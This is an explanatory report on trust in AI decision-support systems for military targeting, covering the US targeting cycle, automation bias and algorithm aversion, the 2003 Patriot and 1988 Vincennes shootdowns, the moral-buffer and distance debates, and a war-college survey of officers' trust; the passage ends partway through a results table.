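# Trust in AI decision support for military targeting, and how remote operation affects judgement

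## How a remote, AI-supported strike is decided, and what trust means

Armed forces use software to find, rank and recommend targets, and the people who decide whether to strike often work far from where the weapon lands. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept or reject. Militaries have used computerised decision aids for decades. Older ones apply fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, while newer ones learn statistical patterns from large datasets (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and intelligence software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command held licences for it by early 2026, and also mentions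 Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and Ukraine's Delta.

Remote operation means controlling a weapon or judging a target through sensors and screens, away from the place of the strike. Researchers and officers disagree about how this affects judgement, and about whether the users of targeting software trust it too much or too little. Both disputes depend on who decides what. A strike usually involves a series of decisions made by different people at different desks.

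### From sensor data to an approved target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public manual, describes the US military's targeting procedure. It predates the wide use of Maven, so it covers the human decisions, and later sources are needed to show where AI enters. The manual divides targeting by timing, so the same rocket launcher can fall under either of two categories. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance and either schedule or hold ready. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found, or become reachable, during current operations, usually the present 24 hours.

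A planned target, such as a warehouse at the edge of a town where an armed group may be storing rockets, begins as scattered sensor data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how software could handle this stage. In their hypothetical example, the system combines intercepted calls, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social-media posts from nearby civilians. It then gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm.

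If an analyst decides that the warehouse merits further work, they nominate it and open an electronic folder. Staff fill the folder with evidence of what the building does and how much it matters to the enemy. If the commander sees a high risk that the building has been misread, or that civilians also use it, intelligence agencies can vet the folder. Vetting is optional, and the manual warns against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander.

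In the legal review that follows, a board checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and against whom it may use force. A separate no-strike list contains protected places such as hospitals and schools. Military lawyers advise throughout, but the commander makes the decision.

Planners then match a weapon to the building and estimate collateral damage, which is the expected or actual harm to civilians and civilian objects from an attack on another target. Trained and certified staff make the estimate. Under the manual, the estimate alone cannot decide the strike, because that decision cannot rest on a purely "mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

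Finally, the joint force commander approves, amends or refuses a prioritised list of many targets, including the warehouse. A draft list can hold more targets than there are weapons to strike them, so a target may be dropped for reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

After approval, the force still needs positive identification before it attacks, meaning the degree of certainty the rules require that a target is lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the term more technically, as identification from observed characteristics such as visual appearance or electronic signals. Allies differ on where in the process it belongs. In the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016), Italy entered a reservation that limits positive identification during the execution phase to dynamic targeting. Software can also be used at this late stage, since the functions Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list for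 decision-support systems include formatting orders and sending them to the units that will carry them out.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the warehouse, how the weapon performed and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. The manual lists no separate check on whether the original identification was right, though the assessment of civilian harm may reveal such an error.

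The manual doesn't set how far from the target anyone must be. The staff who build the folder may work in the theatre of war or, in an arrangement US forces call reachback, in another command or agency thousands of kilometres away. The approving commander works from a headquarters. The crew may be in a cockpit above the town or at a ground station on another continent. Quite possibly, nobody in the chain has seen the warehouse except on a screen.

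### Targets that appear during operations

Suppose instead that a drone's camera picks up a truck with a launcher leaving the warehouse. The same kinds of decision are now made in six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor detects the truck (find). Operators point more sensors at it to establish what it is, where it is and how long it will stay within reach (fix). This step includes positive identification. They keep the truck in view (track). Staff then check the law, the restrictions and the likely collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval (target). The crew fires (engage), and someone looks at the result (assess).

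In principle the standard of evidence does not drop, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may have less detail about such a target before they strike it. One aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps with much less coordination. It is harder to establish how crews do this in practice, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

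Rosen and Anderson-Samways extend their illustration to this situation, in which the target is about to move. The analyst asks the software for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. It offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the commander and the lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. Because the software supplied the target, the choice of weapon and the estimate, all three people could miss an error in the underlying data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that such systems shape a decision before any person takes part in it.

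### Support systems and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whereas a decision-support system only makes recommendations. The legal and policy debate has mostly concerned the weapons. For example, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that generates target recommendations.

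The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which the US fielded in the 1980s, could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically if their operators enabled it. Operators who did so no longer decided whether to attack, only whether to intervene. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software strengthens human judgement, which is an empirical question.

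### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will perform as needed, while reliance is acting on the system's output. Researchers measure trust by asking people about their attitudes and reliance by watching what they do. Either can occur without the other. An officer may distrust a system but still follow it because there is no time for anything else, or praise it in a survey and ignore it at the console.

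Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate the system is at the task at hand. If a system recognises tanks well in open desert and poorly in a city, a calibrated user trusts it more in the desert. Trust can therefore be too low as well as too high.

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
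|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice** | Justified reliance | Lost benefit; algorithm aversion if the advice was at least as good as the alternative |
| **Wrong advice** | Commission error | Error caught |

A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error, which the table leaves out, means missing something because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst never looks at a convoy because the software raised no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats both errors as forms of automation bias, which means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject or discount algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative.

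Both terms describe tendencies, so a single bad outcome does not prove either one. Someone who sensibly follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake by doing so.

### What an approval rate can show

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers trust military AI too much, though critics often cite it. If 95 of 100 recommendations are correct, a reviewer who approves those 95 and rejects the 5 wrong ones has a 95% approval rate. A reviewer who approves 90 of the correct ones and all 5 wrong ones has the same rate but has caught no errors.

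A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *h* the share of correct ones that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer approves. The approval rate is then

*A* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Over-reliance depends on *f*, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves, and many values of *f* fit the same approval rate, *A*. The approval rate sets a minimum for *f* once someone has independently measured the share of recommendations that are correct, *p*, and found it to be lower than *A*. If only 80 of 100 recommendations are correct and the reviewer approves 95, the reviewer has approved at least 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so *f* is at least 0.75. In general, when *A* exceeds *p*, *f* is at least (*A* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

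In war, *p* is the hard number to get. Forces may never learn who was in a building they struck, and they learn even less about the targets they declined to strike. Rejections are also ambiguous, since a commander can turn down a sound recommendation because the collateral damage would be too high or no aircraft are available. The figure also excludes omission errors, because nobody approves or rejects a target that the system never raised.

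### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two incidents from the invasion of Iraq have become the standard examples of operators acting on a machine's mistake. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

A British Ministry of Defence inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The track appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence. In the table's terms, this was a commission error. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operation had been largely automatic and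 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That partly supports a diagnosis of over-reliance, but the training, equipment and rules the Army gave the operators were as much at fault as their trust in the machine. The British inquiry also blamed overly broad criteria for classifying a track as a missile, training that did not prepare crews for false alarms, poor communications with other units, and problems with the electronic signals by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly. A more sceptical crew would still have had little time and few means to check the classification.

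### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The case is often used as the counterpart to Patriot. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support the common account of the case, which Kahn and colleagues repeat. In that account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output.

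Aegis collected the sensor data, but people made the identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy". Soon afterwards another operator saw a momentary Mode II signal, a transponder code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported an F-14. A colleague then labelled the track as an F-14 on the large display.

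The airliner never sent that signal. Its transponder sent only a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use but Iranian military aircraft had also used. The operator had left his equipment set to the range of Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, after the airliner had moved away from it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he was picking up a signal from a plane on the ground. In the inquiry, General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, called that explanation plausible but said that nobody could verify the signal's source.

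Recordings from the ship show that the aircraft climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet when the missile struck. But the petty officer tracking it reported over the internal circuit that it was descending towards the ship. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. The medical team that examined the crew suspected "scenario fulfillment", a form of confirmation bias, in which people read new evidence as support for what they already believe. The large screens that the captain relied on did not help, because they could not show altitude in real time.

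It is still unclear how much the false report mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters used. The investigators could not recover what the captain's console had displayed, and the American military was judging its own people.

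Fogarty's investigation did at least correct the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first described the plane as diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and slower. Press reports then oversimplified in the opposite direction, as in Time's headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

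The *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion because the crew had no recommendation about the aircraft's identity to reject. Within about seven minutes, they left correct altitude data unread, which is a kind of under-reliance, and accepted a stray transponder reading as the airliner's, which is closer to a commission error.

### Three kinds of distance

The *Vincennes* also shows why "distance" is an ambiguous word. The crew were close to the airliner by the usual measure, about eight nautical miles away when the missile hit, and they believed that their lives were at risk. But they could not feasibly identify the aircraft by sight, and everything they knew about it came through consoles, headsets and other people's reports. Their superior, aboard a ship at the pier in Bahrain, agreed to the engagement on condition that they warn the aircraft first. According to the U.S. Department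 of Defense, his staff had no time to verify the information from the *Vincennes*.

Physical distance is the number of kilometres between the person and the strike, and it usually determines whether that person is in danger. Perception through a screen is a separate factor, which depends on what the sensors pick up, what the display leaves out and how much of the scene fits in the frame. A person can also be separated from the unit on the ground, or the force closest to events, and so lack its local knowledge and the means to question it.

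These can vary independently. A fighter pilot may be directly above a target and see it only as a shape in a targeting display. A drone crew on another continent may watch a house in good video for days while talking to soldiers near it. An analyst in the same country as the strike may have neither the video nor the radio link. The frigate *Sides* was some 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes* and was not in the gunfight. It tracked the same airliner by radar, and its captain judged it no threat, although he was no better placed to see it.

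A comparison of drone crews with pilots in cockpits therefore varies physical distance and personal danger, but both groups are still in front of a screen. A laboratory study that shows some participants a degraded image varies only perception. Different results from the two may not conflict, because the studies test different things.

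## The main views on relying on AI and on acting from a distance

People who disagree about AI in targeting often agree about how a target gets from sensor data to an approved list. They disagree about how reviewers handle recommendations, and about how working through a screen from several thousand kilometres away affects those reviewers' judgement. The two disputes are logically separate, so someone can think that approvals have become a formality and also that drone crews judge more carefully than pilots in cockpits.

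### Approval as a formality

Supporters often describe decision-support systems as mere aids that leave legal safeguards unchanged because a person still decides. The international lawyers Dorsey and Bo (2025) reject this view in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets is already part of the decision, and that it can constrain or even exclude people's involvement in choices with legal consequences. Their main case is Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023.

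The argument has four steps:

1. The software produces recommendations faster than people can check them from scratch.
2. A reviewer can't see why a machine-learning system picked a particular building or person, so a real check means building the case again from other intelligence.
3. That takes time, and the force adopted the software partly to save time.
4. With little time and no independent evidence, the reviewer accepts the output.

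The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the law of war, says in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) that someone might launch an attack because of a system's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful, and so act as a "human rubber stamp". It expects automation bias to be worst under pressure, when people have the least time to cross-check what they see. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a force that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions.

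Human review of targets can fail even without automation bias, which gets much of the attention in this debate. Suppose a reviewer receives 50 targets in a ten-hour shift, which allows 12 minutes for each. With 500 targets, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. In that time, with nothing to read except the software's own summary, even a thoroughly sceptical reviewer could not tell a rocket store from a grain store, and so could only approve or reject all the recommendations rather than sort the good from the bad.

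Approval is a formality when a reviewer approves wrong recommendations about as often as correct ones, even if the reviewer rejects a third of all recommendations.

In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Dorsey and Luke Moffett, a professor of human rights law, argue that people may not contest a recommendation even when they could, because they see an algorithm's output as neutral and objective. If an algorithm flags someone's daily routine as suspicious, the label carries more authority than an analyst's hunch would. Dorsey and Moffett also object to how officials use the word "precision", since a missile can land within metres of its aim point and still destroy the wrong building if the target was misidentified.

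A related worry concerns proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but no formula converts the military value of, say, a bridge into a number of lives. A policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warns that commanders may come to treat the whole judgement as a calculation because software gives them a number for part of it.

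Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, doubts that better reviewing alone could solve the problem. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes agency as distributed between people and machines, across many places and connected systems. On this view, by the time an officer reads the final list, other people and programs have already determined which data to collect, which patterns count as hostile and which targets come first.

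These critics don't oppose all use of the software. Dorsey and Moffett say so explicitly, and the ICRC told the United Nations that well-designed systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. But in the foreword to a report on decision-support systems, the ICRC also says that technical indicators can never replace the judgements the law requires of people, such as whether someone is a lawful target. A commander would still have to make those judgements even if the system were extremely accurate.

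The factual part of the argument would be weakened if reviewers with wartime workloads rejected wrong recommendations far more often than sound ones. It also assumes that forces use the time the software saves to strike more targets. If they used that time for extra checking, the software could make approval more careful.

### The moral buffer

Even a reviewer who checks carefully may feel less responsible for the result. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, defined a "moral buffer" as a form of psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. In her account, something like an interface or an automated recommendation can create this buffer.

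She suggests several ways it could form. People tend to treat computers as agents, often without noticing. Airline pilots, for instance, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight-management software, especially when it acts on its own and gives them little feedback. People also tend to feel less responsible in groups than alone, and they may treat the computer as another group member who shares the blame. An operator who handles only one part of a large task may lose sight of the task's purpose. Finally, the interface distances the operator from the consequences.

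Cummings distinguishes the buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people switch off their moral standards to do something reprehensible. A buffer can arise without that motive, but it makes responsibility more ambiguous, which can make disengagement easier.

Cummings's clearest example is APACHE, a system hospitals used to estimate when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it as one source among several. She worried that, because its recommendations were consistently accurate, overworked staff would begin to follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer had made the decision to end life support. On this account, a good record strengthens the buffer, so better software would not remove the problem and might worsen it.

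She found a smaller example in a military mission-planning tool that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She thought making the work seem fun was the wrong way to relieve the stress of planning an attack.

The moral buffer differs from automation bias in that it concerns how responsible people feel rather than how they behave. An officer could follow bad advice and feel fully responsible for doing so, or check the advice thoroughly and still feel that the machine had chosen the target. Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility, and her examples illustrate it but do not show how common it is. A fair test would need to compare software with human advisers, because a commander can also shift responsibility onto people by saying "intelligence told me it was a rocket store". The buffer is a problem specific to machines only if people shift more responsibility onto software than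 onto colleagues.

### Calibrated trust

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, agrees with much of the critics' account of the problem. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) writes that the idea of a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security", and she treats automation bias as the chief danger when people and machines work together. She disagrees with the critics about how to respond, arguing that armed forces can change how their people use machines and should therefore design, test and train for calibrated trust. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who has published with her, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, hold related views.

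Kahn sees AI as the next stage in a long history of moving work from the operator into the weapon. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb. Laser guidance let a crew mark the target with a beam, and by the late 1990s a crew could attach a guidance kit and enter coordinates. Ideally, she says, AI will take over more of this technical work and leave people more time for larger choices, including whether an attack complies with the law.

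She also denies that more human control is always safer. Under the Navy's flight manual, an F/A-18 pilot launching from an aircraft carrier by catapult should stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who grabs the stick makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible without exercising direct control. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which is about weapons rather than recommendation software, makes a similar point. A designer who asks someone to watch a weapon until impact and abort the attack if necessary may be giving them a task at which people are very likely to fail.

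This camp argues that the software should be compared with what people would do without it. Analysts get tired, overlook things and misread images. Suppose analysts correctly identify 85 of 100 objects and the software correctly identifies 95. An officer who distrusts the software and always sides with the analysts accepts ten more mistakes per 100 objects. Some of those mistakes could be failures to recognise civilians whom the software had correctly identified.

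Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, thinks his own field has neglected algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on machines that psychologists have described. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he argues that people often feel this reluctance when the stakes are high, as they are in a decision to strike. He complains that legal and ethical scholars have instead repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations, mostly without evidence from targeting, until it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He has also helped run an experiment on the question.

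Kahn is optimistic because armed forces have unusual power over the people who use their systems. Unlike a company with its customers, an army can order users to take a course before they start. It can also restrict a system to tasks it has been approved for, discipline those who misuse it and draw on decades of work with complex automation. She thinks militaries could become better than the commercial sector at managing these risks, and she wants adoption to be "neither too slow nor too careless".

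The catapult example supports only part of this case. Carrier launches are repetitive and well understood, and everyone on deck sees immediately if one goes wrong. Target identification often has none of these advantages, since a force may never find out who was in the building. The ICRC notes that AI performs well when it has clearly defined goals, and Human Rights Watch argues that testing and simulation can only partly assess these systems. If nobody knows how accurate a system is in a particular city, its users cannot tell how much to trust it there.

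The case for calibrated trust therefore holds only if the military knows how accurate the system is for the task at hand, training changes how people respond to it, and officers can reject its advice without harming their careers. The case would fail if well-trained personnel who knew a system's error rate still followed wrong recommendations about as often as right ones. It would also be much weaker if militaries routinely fielded such systems without the testing and training that Kahn relies on.

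### More lawful targets

Shereshevsky also argues, with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, that decision-support systems could erode restraint in war even if every target they produced were lawful.

The law of war consists mainly of prohibitions and permissions. It forbids attacks on civilians, and it permits attacks on enemy fighters and military objects without requiring them. Armies leave many lawful targets alone. They may have moral or practical reasons, or they may be unable to find and attack them all. So the law has always allowed more destruction than an army can carry out.

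Software can produce targets much faster than people can. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The proportionality rule may not limit total civilian deaths, because commanders apply it to each attack separately. If a commander expects each of 100 lawful strikes to kill two civilians, the expected toll is 200. With 1,000 such strikes it is 2,000, even though each strike passes the same test.

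Dorsey and Moffett also warn that AI may bring more targets but not better ones, though their concern is weak evidence and an expanding idea of who counts as a target. Shereshevsky and Shany's argument holds even for a perfect system, because a reviewer with well-calibrated trust would approve each target and the destruction would still grow.

One remedy they consider is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume an attack illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would struggle to define "high-value", and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

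Shereshevsky is clear that his argument is theoretical. Its weak point is the assumption that a shortage of targets is what limits how much armies strike. Under American doctrine, planners already expect draft target lists to exceed the supply of weapons, and where bombs or aircraft are the limit, more targets would mainly give planners more choice. Shereshevsky himself asks whether an army fighting a hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without the software. His argument would be weaker if a comparison of campaigns showed that target lists grew sharply while the number of strikes did not.

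### Distance and the resistance to killing

The case against remote operation starts from the claim that most ordinary people find it very hard to kill someone they can see. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, made this idea famous in his book *On Killing* (1995). He arranges weapons on a scale from bare hands and knives through rifles to artillery and bombers, and argues that resistance to killing falls as the distance grows. At close range a soldier sees that the other person is young or old, angry or afraid, and can't deny that they are human or that he is responsible for the death, while a bomber crew can easily deny both.

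Grossman also describes a "mechanical" distance created by equipment. A thermal sight or a video screen can put a psychological barrier between two people who are physically close. Cummings based her account of the moral buffer partly on this idea, so her account bears on both the dispute about distance and the one about software.

Philip Alston made a similar argument about drones in 2010, when he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He saw "a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing" because crews work thousands of miles from the battlefield, through computer screens and audio feeds. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, quotes the passage to argue against it.

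The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives the fullest version of the argument in *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), though he goes on to dispute part of it. He starts from Aristotle's two conditions for holding someone responsible, which are that nobody forced them to act and that they knew what they were doing. He thinks remote killing threatens the second condition. The crew of the *Enola Gay*, which dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, saw a flash and a cloud of smoke but not the people underneath. In one sense they knew what they had done, but they lacked the kind of knowledge that might have moved them.

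Coeckelbergh then compares fighting hand to hand with fighting through a screen. In a fist fight, each person sees, hears and feels the other's body, and recognises a vulnerability like his own. On a screen, the other person may be a dot or an item of data. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, Coeckelbergh adds that the operator sees a target from the start, because analysts, lawyers and software have already labelled the person on the screen. It would therefore be too simple to say that the operator first sees a human being and then fails to feel sympathy. He concludes that technologies which bridge physical distance tend to create moral distance.

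The concern about distance includes two separate claims, that it weakens restraint and that it impairs understanding. Someone could be more willing to kill from a distance but still identify targets correctly, or be as reluctant as anyone else but misunderstand the situation. Alston's warning is mainly about willingness to kill, while Coeckelbergh's covers both.

Jeangène Vilmer, a French scholar who has interviewed his country's drone crews, objects that some of the worst crimes of recent decades were committed up close. In Rwanda the main weapon was the machete. In Haditha in 2005, US Marines shot 24 unarmed Iraqi civilians from close range. These cases show that seeing a victim's face often doesn't stop a killer. They don't refute Grossman's comparison, which assumes that other conditions stay the same. Grossman also gives weight to authority, group pressure and the killer's character,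 and Coeckelbergh grants that propaganda or drugs can overcome the effect of closeness.

Grossman's theory would be damaged more if remote crews, under the same rules and with the same information, hesitated as much as crews near the target. Drones are an especially good test of the theory because their crews can be far from the victim and still have a good view. On Grossman's scale, physical distance and a poor view usually go together. A knife fighter is close to the victim and sees them clearly, while a bomber crew is far away and sees them poorly or not at all.

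### Fear, time and a long view of the target

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Coeckelbergh quotes, wrote that distance weapons overcome fighters' resistance to killing and their fear of being killed. Critics of drones concentrate on the loss of that resistance, while defenders of drones point out that frightened people make bad decisions.

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state should not make its own people run deadly risks that do nothing for a just mission. If an uninhabited aircraft can do the job just as well, he thinks the state has a duty to use it. He also questioned whether drones had introduced any new unfairness, since a pilot high above the battlefield in an F-22 is already in an unequal fight with a tribal warrior who has a rocket-propelled grenade.

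Safety may also allow better judgement. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. A drone crew who wait too long may lose an aircraft or a target, but not their own lives, so they can look again or ask for advice. This advantage shrinks when they are protecting troops under fire. As Jeangène Vilmer notes, a crew who hold back then may indirectly cause the deaths of soldiers on their own side.

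His central argument is that perception and what he calls epistemic distance, or how much someone knows about the other person, matter more than physical distance, which he considers the wrong thing to measure. A drone crew may follow someone for weeks and learn who their family and friends are, which makes the crew epistemically closer than an infantryman who looks an enemy in the eye but knows nothing else about him.

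Jeangène Vilmer argues that drone crews bear a heavier responsibility than jet pilots because they may do more of the work in a strike. He says a jet pilot typically receives a target that other people have chosen, drops a bomb and leaves, whereas a drone crew may search the area, decide who looks suspicious, track them, fire and then count the dead.

Drone operators also work as part of a large team. He reports that four Reaper drones need about 210 people for a day of continuous operation, including intelligence analysts and lawyers. The French put four people in each Reaper cockpit, including an intelligence officer and an image specialist, and encourage them to disagree. He believes that this limits the biases of any one member. Cummings argues that designers should involve as few people as possible, so that nobody can shift responsibility to the group. Both could be right, since a larger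 crew might catch more mistakes while each member feels less responsible for them.

Coeckelbergh reaches a similar position in the second half of his paper. Drone crews spend far more time watching than shooting, and powerful cameras show them parents, children and daily routines. The crews start to imagine stories about the people they watch and to see lives like their own. He calls this "empathic bridging" and argues that it makes killing harder, an unintended effect of a technology built for killing. But he concedes that the bridging does not seem to prevent operators from killing, and that it is weaker than what happens face to face. He relied on press interviews with crews and officers, and called for more direct research.

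This case has two gaps. The first is that Jeangène Vilmer's French example doesn't show that remoteness improves judgement. When he wrote, France flew its drones from bases in the theatre of war, and he praises the arrangement because crews could meet the special forces they supported and learn about local life. Those benefits come from being near, and they support his claim that drone warfare is less remote than people think.

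The other gap is that watching someone for longer does not necessarily produce more accurate knowledge of him. The stories that Coeckelbergh describes could humanise a farmer, but a crew who already suspect him could as easily build a story in which every errand is a delivery for the enemy. Someone who defends remote operation because it allows long observation has to assume that observation corrects mistaken suspicions more often than it strengthens them. Evidence that crews misidentify people as often after hours of watching as after minutes would undermine that assumption.

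AI could end people's long observation of targets altogether. Dorsey and Moffett point out that the Pentagon first presented Project Maven as a way to help analysts process drone footage and reduce their mental burden. Empathic bridging depends on people doing that tedious work. If software processes the video and a person sees only the recommendation, that person is as far from the target as a drone crew but hasn't spent the weeks observing it that were supposed to make up for the distance.

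### Questions of fact

Some of this disagreement would survive any experiment. No error rate could settle whether the law should reserve certain judgements for people. Nor could a measurement decide whether it is dishonourable to kill without risking one's own life, a complaint that Jeangène Vilmer traces back to ancient Greek attitudes to archers. Other parts depend on things that researchers could, at least in principle, observe:

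- Do reviewers with a realistic workload reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones? Dorsey and Bo's argument implies that the difference is small. Kahn's implies that testing and training can make it large.
- Do people follow software more readily than a human analyst who gives the same advice, or less readily? The answer may change with the expected civilian harm, or with how much evidence they can see.
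- Do users feel less responsible for a strike that software recommended than for one that a colleague recommended?
- When software saves time, do armed forces spend it on checking or on more strikes? Shereshevsky and Shany's argument depends on this, and on whether a force runs out of targets before it runs out of weapons.
- With the same target, picture and rules, is someone far away and safe readier to fire than someone nearby or in danger?
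- Do hours of video correct a mistaken identification, or do they make the people watching more confident in it?

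## What military personnel say they would trust

Much of the research on military personnel asks what they think of AI, so it measures trust rather than reliance. It can still show which features of a system make people more or less willing to say they trust it.

Most of the American evidence comes from Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Most were field-grade officers, such as majors and colonels, and the military draws its future generals and admirals from these classes. Lushenko gives the fullest account in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he reports that nearly 100 officers supplied more than 800 ratings.

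### The war-college experiment

Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment, a survey in which several features of a scenario vary at random so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each. Every officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against a peer adversary. Nine features then varied:

- where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space)
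- its purpose (strikes, intelligence collection, communication relay or protection)
- its precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- who controlled it (a person, a person and the machine together, or the machine alone)
- how many civilians died
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- whether US rules, international rules or no rules governed it
- which other country had adopted it, from France to China

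Each officer rated nine scenarios from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral and one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

Suppose an officer gives a 3 to an airborne strike system with moderate precision and a 4 to a ground-based intelligence system with maximum precision. The higher rating may not be due to precision, because the platform and purpose also differ. But across 800 ratings, the maximum-precision and moderate-precision scenarios have roughly the same mix of platforms, purposes and death tolls. The maximum-precision scenarios averaged 0.70 and the moderate-precision scenarios 0.59. The gap of 0.11, a little under half a step on the five-point scale, is therefore an estimate of the effect of precision alone.

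Strictly speaking, these effects are changes in the average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. An effect of 0.11 therefore doesn't mean that 11 more officers in every 100 would trust the system.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust | p-value | Average trust after the change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | < 0.001 | 0.47 (0.43–0.50) |
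| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | < 0.001 | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | < 0.001 | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) |
| International rules instead of none | +0.09 | < 0.01 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | < 0.05 | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) |
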